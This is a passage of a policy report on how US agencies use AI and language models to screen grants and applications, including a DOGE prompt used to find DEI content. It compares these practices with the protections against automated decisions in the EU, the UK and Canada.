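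Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must amend only "to the extent practicable" and before extending them at the latest. The first criticism seems right, but researchers disagree about how to measure neutrality, and a fixed score would encourage vendors to train their models for the test. The order also told OMB to allow for technical limits and avoid being too prescriptive. A reasonable compromise, which M-26-04 permits but does not require, would be for agencies to run their own tests on the files they plan to sort, changing only the political party named.

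### Would the neutrality rules have stopped the humanities prompt?

Critics also object that these rules govern the model an agency buys but not the prompts its officials write. Fox's prompt, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", is a good case for testing that objection.

The neutrality principle would not have prevented DOGE's screening, which even a perfectly neutral model could have carried out. The order expressly allows partisan judgments that the user prompts for, and Fox, the user, put the political criterion into the prompt himself. This exception makes sense, because an official may have good reasons to ask for a partisan argument or to sort speeches by ideology.

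Truth-seeking might have helped a little. A more truthful model would probably not have added "#DEI" to a summary of a book about plastics, or treated flap books as a matter of inclusivity. It might also have marked some descriptions as unclear if Fox had allowed answers other than "Yes" or "No". But the question was so broad that even the most truthful model available would very likely have answered "Yes" for the documentary on the Colfax massacre.

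The criticism is therefore mostly right about this case. An agency can ask a vendor for a model's standing instructions, but M-26-04 does not require the agency to disclose its own prompts to anyone. If an official uses a free account, there may be no contract to include the principles in.

Defenders of the order could answer that purchasing rules should not limit what elected officials choose to ask, and that the Constitution already does. M-25-21 is more relevant. If the agency had classified Fox's tool as high-impact, it would have had to state the tool's purpose and test it on real descriptions. This would have given it a chance to notice that the question was much broader than the president's order.

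### Who checks from outside?

**Public inventories** can reveal uses that nobody had reported. FedScoop learned from the health department's inventory that the department had two tools for applying the orders against DEI. Brookings counted 41 participating agencies in 2025, up from 21 in 2023. The inventory did not reveal DOGE's use of ChatGPT, and it can't correct a doubtful classification. In 2024 the health department listed four uses that needed extra risk management. FedScoop found that at least three of them were still on the department's 2025 list, and none had the high-impact label.

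The Advancing American AI Act requires the inventories, but the Small Business Administration (SBA) went years without publishing one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigated and reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026) that the SBA had published its first inventory in March 2026, although the government had been developing the requirement since 2020. Officials could not explain the gap, citing missing documents and staff turnover. The SBA accepted GAO's recommendation to set up proper procedures, but GAO cannot force it to do so.

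Within weeks, a House committee responded by unanimously approving a bill that would require the SBA to report every year on the benefits and risks of its AI, according to FedScoop. Both chambers still had to approve the bill. Congress also depends on what agencies tell it, and Veterans Affairs sent two senators a list of cancelled contracts that was full of errors.

The SBA's inspector general noticed that the agency's new inventory left out its pandemic-loan fraud pilot. The agency had signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir in January 2026 for the pilot, described in contract documents as a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". The inspector general disputed managers' view that the pilot was not high-impact. He also found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. FedScoop reports that the agency agreed to all six of his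 recommendations. The omission from the inventory is the most useful of the SBA findings, because an inspector general can question managers about a tool that the public has not heard of. The reported findings concern governance and include no estimate of how many honest borrowers the tool would flag.

Freedom of information requests can produce internal documents, but some of the released records are already public. For example, a file of records on DOGE and AI posted by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, includes pages that reproduce M-25-21, which OMB had already published.

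A request also can't produce a prompt that nobody kept. Under the National Archives guidance, a prompt is likely to be a federal record if someone saves it in an agency system and either circulates it or uses it for official purposes. Text that exists only in an official's ChatGPT history may not count as "received" by the agency. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that staff need not keep AI material they use only for "personal convenience". Fox's prompt served an official purpose, so it should qualify as a record if he saved it, but a similar prompt left in a chatbot account could be very hard to find.

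None of these checks uncovered the humanities prompt. The grantees obtained it by suing.

### Can an affected person enforce the rules?

Enforcement is mostly internal. Agency heads and chief AI officers are responsible for compliance, and OMB can demand reports and review what they have done. M-25-21 sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using a non-compliant tool. M-26-04 gives agencies a remedy against vendors but provides none against an agency that writes a bad prompt.

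An applicant or grantee can't sue simply because an agency broke these rules. OMB states in M-25-21 that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". The order on "woke AI" and OPM's hiring memo have similar clauses. People who want to challenge a decision need another source of law, such as the Constitution or the Administrative Procedure Act.

The rules could help grantees indirectly by creating evidence. If an agency tested a tool, recorded that 40% of its flags were wrong and used it anyway, a grantee's lawyer would want to use that record in court. But an agency doesn't have to write such a record if it decides that the tool is not high-impact.

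## What protection do the EU, the UK and Canada give?

A US agency can use a model to sort applications without telling the applicants, and they can't sue the agency for breaking OMB's rules in doing so. In the EU and the UK, people have enforceable rights under data protection law, which governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. Canada relies mainly on a directive to its own departments, which gives applicants weaker legal rights but covers more kinds of software.

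*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) distinguishes automated systems that replace an official's decision from those that only support it. In the EU and the UK, a person's strongest rights depend on showing that the official didn't really decide. In Canada, most of the duties apply to both kinds of system.

### When does EU law treat a decision as automated?

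Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this as a ban, so it applies even if the person doesn't object. The ban doesn't apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A public agency will usually need such a law to make these decisions.

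Under joint guidelines from European regulators, an agency cannot escape the ban on "solely" automated decisions by having an official sign the result as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied the same idea to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts, finding that the company's human involvement was little more than symbolic.

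More recent guidance covers human review of automated decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that Dutch reviewers must consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used. In its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high.

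The Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the woman would otherwise have had no effective protection, because Article 22 would not have covered SCHUFA and the bank could not have explained the score.

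A vendor's flag could count as a decision in the same way if officials nearly always follow it. The Court set no threshold, though, and the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. It is unclear whether an official who follows a model 70% of the time, as the Los Angeles caseworkers reported doing, "draws strongly" on it. It is also doubtful whether a summary counts, since it gives no verdict to follow.

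### The right to an explanation

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision covered by Article 22. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case against the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check had found her a poor credit risk.

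The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be acceptable. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

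This standard is hard to apply to a language model because the reason it generates may not match what produced its label. But an agency could change one fact in the file, rerun the model several times and report whether the label changed. The agency would have trouble explaining the "principles" without disclosing the criterion in its prompt. A European in the position of the humanities grantees could therefore ask something close to Fox's question without first suing over the grant, provided she knew or suspected that the decision was automated.

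### Data that reveal political opinions

Article 9 of the GDPR bars organisations from processing "special categories" of data, which include political opinions, race, religion and health, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice has held that this protection covers information from which someone could deduce a sensitive trait. A list of a person's donations could therefore be protected even if no political party appears on it.

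One exception covers opinions that a person has plainly made public, so an agency may sometimes read a political post. But that exception does not permit a solely automated decision based on the post. Such a decision requires suitable safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

These rules could make it harder to test a model for political lean, because an agency has to know which party people support to compare the model's error rates for supporters of different parties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets agencies use sensitive data to detect and correct certain biases in AI systems, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. An agency doesn't need this permission if it tests the model by swapping party names in invented files.

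### Which public uses are high-risk under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and those most relevant to public agencies are:

- deciding eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare
- admitting or assessing students
- recruiting and managing staff
- assessing people or evidence in law enforcement
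- examining asylum, visa and residence applications, and assessing risks at the border
- helping judges research and interpret facts and law
- identifying or categorising people from biometric data
- prioritising emergency calls
- running critical infrastructure safely.

Grants to artists, scholars and companies are not on the list. A cultural grant is unlikely to count as an "essential" benefit, a category that mainly covers help with needs such as illness, old age, unemployment and housing.

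A system with a listed use can also be exempt from the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The maker of an asylum summary tool might claim this exemption, which raises much the same problem as the US "principal basis" test. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means using their data to evaluate personal characteristics.

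An agency that uses a high-risk system must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Before first using the system, the agency must assess its effects on fundamental rights. It must tell people when the system makes or helps to make a decision about them. If the decision significantly harms them, they can ask for an explanation of the system's role. This right applies even if an official made the final decision, so it would fill the biggest gap in Article 22.

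None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the regulation adopted in July 2026 moved the date for Annex III uses to December 2, 2027. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The right to an explanation was not formally postponed, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it can hardly be used before December 2027.

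An agency that starts using a system before December 2027 has until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the system's design. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

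The Act's bans on certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, have mostly applied since February 2025. The 2026 regulation did not amend the GDPR. A separate proposal to reword the GDPR's Article 22 appears not to have become law.

### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept a version of the GDPR after it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with four new articles, which have been fully in force since February 5, 2026. They do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

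An agency can now let software make a significant decision without needing one of the three old exceptions, but it must give the person information about the decision and let her respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene. A restriction similar to the old one still applies to decisions that use special categories of data, including political opinions. For these decisions, the agency needs explicit consent for all the data it uses, or a substantial public interest together with a law or a contract that makes the decision necessary.

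The safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not define this phrase, but anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government innovation office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review should be timely, competent and meaningful rather than token. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, published draft guidance on March 31, 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

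With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that a given kind of human involvement is or isn't meaningful, so a future government could declare that approving a list is enough. The Act already requires less human involvement for the intelligence services, because the rules on automated decisions don't apply to them if a person merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result.

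UK courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it, which matters for tools that support officials. If caseworkers read all the evidence, as the Home Office maintains, an asylum seeker has no right under these articles to learn that a model summarised her interview.

People can use other laws against such tools. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* describes a Home Office system for visa applications that used nationality as a risk factor. The department suspended the system after critics accused it of "entrenched racism". The system sorted applications for officials to decide, so a rule limited to solely automated decisions might not have covered it.

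### How fully do UK departments publish their tools?

Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the UK government asks public bodies to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The record describes the tool's purpose and data, who is responsible for it, and how humans oversee it. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but by policy rather than statute.

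Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. The number has probably grown since, but nobody outside government knows how many tools qualify, so outsiders can't tell from the number of records how complete the register is.

Even a complete register would be of limited use to someone refused a benefit. It would show that a department uses a certain tool, and she could then ask whether the tool had handled her case. But she would have to consult the register herself, whereas the information required for a solely automated decision would come with the refusal.

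### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems developed or bought after April 1, 2020, and older ones that departments significantly modify. The directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The guide lists a résumé-screening tool, a recommendation to approve or deny a benefit, and a summary that officers use to determine eligibility. The directive would clearly cover the summary of the cook's statement.

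The directive also covers some systems that don't use AI. It would cover a keyword search like Fox's "Detection Codes" if used to assess applicants, because an official chose the words by judgement. It would not cover a program that only enforced a legal age limit. The directive includes pilots that affect real clients but excludes national security systems. It applies to about 97 institutions, not including the tax agency.

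Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 75. The system's score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines its level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III and anything higher Level IV.

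A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores about 53%, which is Level III. After the deduction it has 76.5 points, or about 45%, and drops to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is a strange rule for a risk assessment, because a department that knows little about a vendor's model could score lower than one that has investigated it.

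The duties increase with the level. The table lists the duties in the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation published | Individual explanation with any denial | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
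| Expert review of the system | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human makes the final decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |

At every level, departments must also test for unintended bias, monitor results and tell people how they can challenge a decision. A Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees spending.

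The government has since revised the directive. The Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed extending notice to Level I and requiring departments to record complaints and staff overrides of the system. It also proposed requiring people to review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness at Levels III and IV. The government's October 2025 page on the assessment cites a reporting duty introduced in the draft, so at least part of the draft was adopted. But some section numbers differ, so the draft is not a reliable guide to the final wording.

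There is little evidence on compliance. In the Government of Canada's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board Secretariat set out to increase and verify compliance, which suggests that it was not satisfied with either the level of compliance or the checks on it. Nobody appears to have published what share of the systems that need an assessment have one. Policy Options' *Carney’s AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) cites immigration errors and breakdowns in social assistance as failures of automated services, but these don't show how often departments break the directive.

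The directive is policy, so a department that ignores it answers mainly to the Treasury Board. An applicant can ask a court to review the decision itself, but the use of AI may not help her case. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an immigration case, the applicant objected that software had helped prepare the refusal. The Federal Court replied that it had to judge whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI.

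### One refused grant under three systems

Suppose a playwright asks her national culture ministry for money to stage a play about a rent strike. The ministry uses an LLM to judge whether each project is "political", without defining the word, and the model labels 500 applications as political, including hers. An official approves the list of 500 refusals in two hours, or about 14 seconds each. In its letter, the ministry tells her only that the project does not fit its priorities.

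**In the EU**, she would have a strong argument that the decision was automated, since nobody can assess an application in 14 seconds. The ministry might reply that losing a discretionary grant is not a "similarly significant" effect. That reply would be weak if the grant was most of her income for the year, but stronger if it was a few hundred euros.

If Article 22 applies, the ministry should have told her about the automated decision and its logic when it collected her data. She could demand an explanation that meets the Dun & Bradstreet standard. The refusal would also be unlawful unless a law authorised such decisions. The AI Act would probably not help her even after 2027, because cultural grants are not on its list of high-risk uses.

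**In the UK**, she could argue that 14 seconds is not meaningful involvement. If she succeeded, the ministry would have to give her information about the decision, hear her objections and let a person reconsider it. But the decision would no longer be unlawful merely because no law authorises automated refusals, unless the ministry had used data revealing her political opinions.

That exception could decide the British case and would strengthen the European one. A play about a rent strike doesn't necessarily reveal what its author thinks of rent strikes, and the model labelled the project, not her. The argument would be much stronger if her application described her as a campaigner for tenants and the model's output gave this as the reason for the label. She would need the prompt and the output to check this.

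**In Canada**, she would not need to prove that the official failed to review her application, because the directive covers a label that assists an official. If the system was at Level II, the ministry should have told applicants about it in advance and sent her a real explanation with the refusal. At Level III, a human would have had to make the final decision. At least under the 2023 wording, the official could claim to have made that decision by approving the list. The draft's requirement to review each output for accuracy would make that claim much harder to defend.

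Her protection would also depend on which body awarded the grant. The directive covers the Department of Canadian Heritage but appears not to cover the Canada Council for the Arts, a Crown corporation and major funder of artists.

| | EU | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she should be told | That the decision was automated, and how it worked | Information about the automated decision | That the ministry uses the system, and why it refused her |
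| What she could demand | An explanation of how her data led to the refusal, and a lawful new decision | A chance to respond and a human review | The published assessment and the usual ways to challenge a refusal |
| What she could realistically win | A new decision, and compensation for any harm she can prove | A new decision, and compensation if the ministry broke the rules and harmed her | A new decision if a court finds the refusal unfair or unreasonable |

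The entries for the EU and the UK apply to decisions that count as automated, and the entry for Canada applies to systems at Level II or above.

The rules on automated decisions would not by themselves win her the grant in any of the three systems. An official who read the whole application could still refuse it for being political. To challenge that criterion, she would need other law, such as protections for free expression, protections against discrimination, or a funding statute that doesn't allow the criterion. The rules on automated decisions are better suited to correcting a wrong label, for example if the model had flagged a play about office politics as political.

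### What if the applicant is a theatre company?

The GDPR and its UK version protect living individuals, so a theatre company applying for the same grant could not rely on Article 22 or the new British articles. The playwright named in its application could ask for the data the ministry held about her, but she would have trouble showing that a refusal addressed to the company was a decision about her. The company could still rely on ordinary administrative law and its right to free expression, but it would have no special right to learn about the model.

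Because of this gap, the EU's best-known protection against automated decisions would not have covered the organisations that received most of the notices in the US humanities grant cancellations.

Canada's directive counts both businesses and individuals as clients, so a company would get much the same notice and explanation as the playwright. The guide doesn't mention charities or universities, which receive many cultural grants, but there is no obvious reason to give them less protection than a business.
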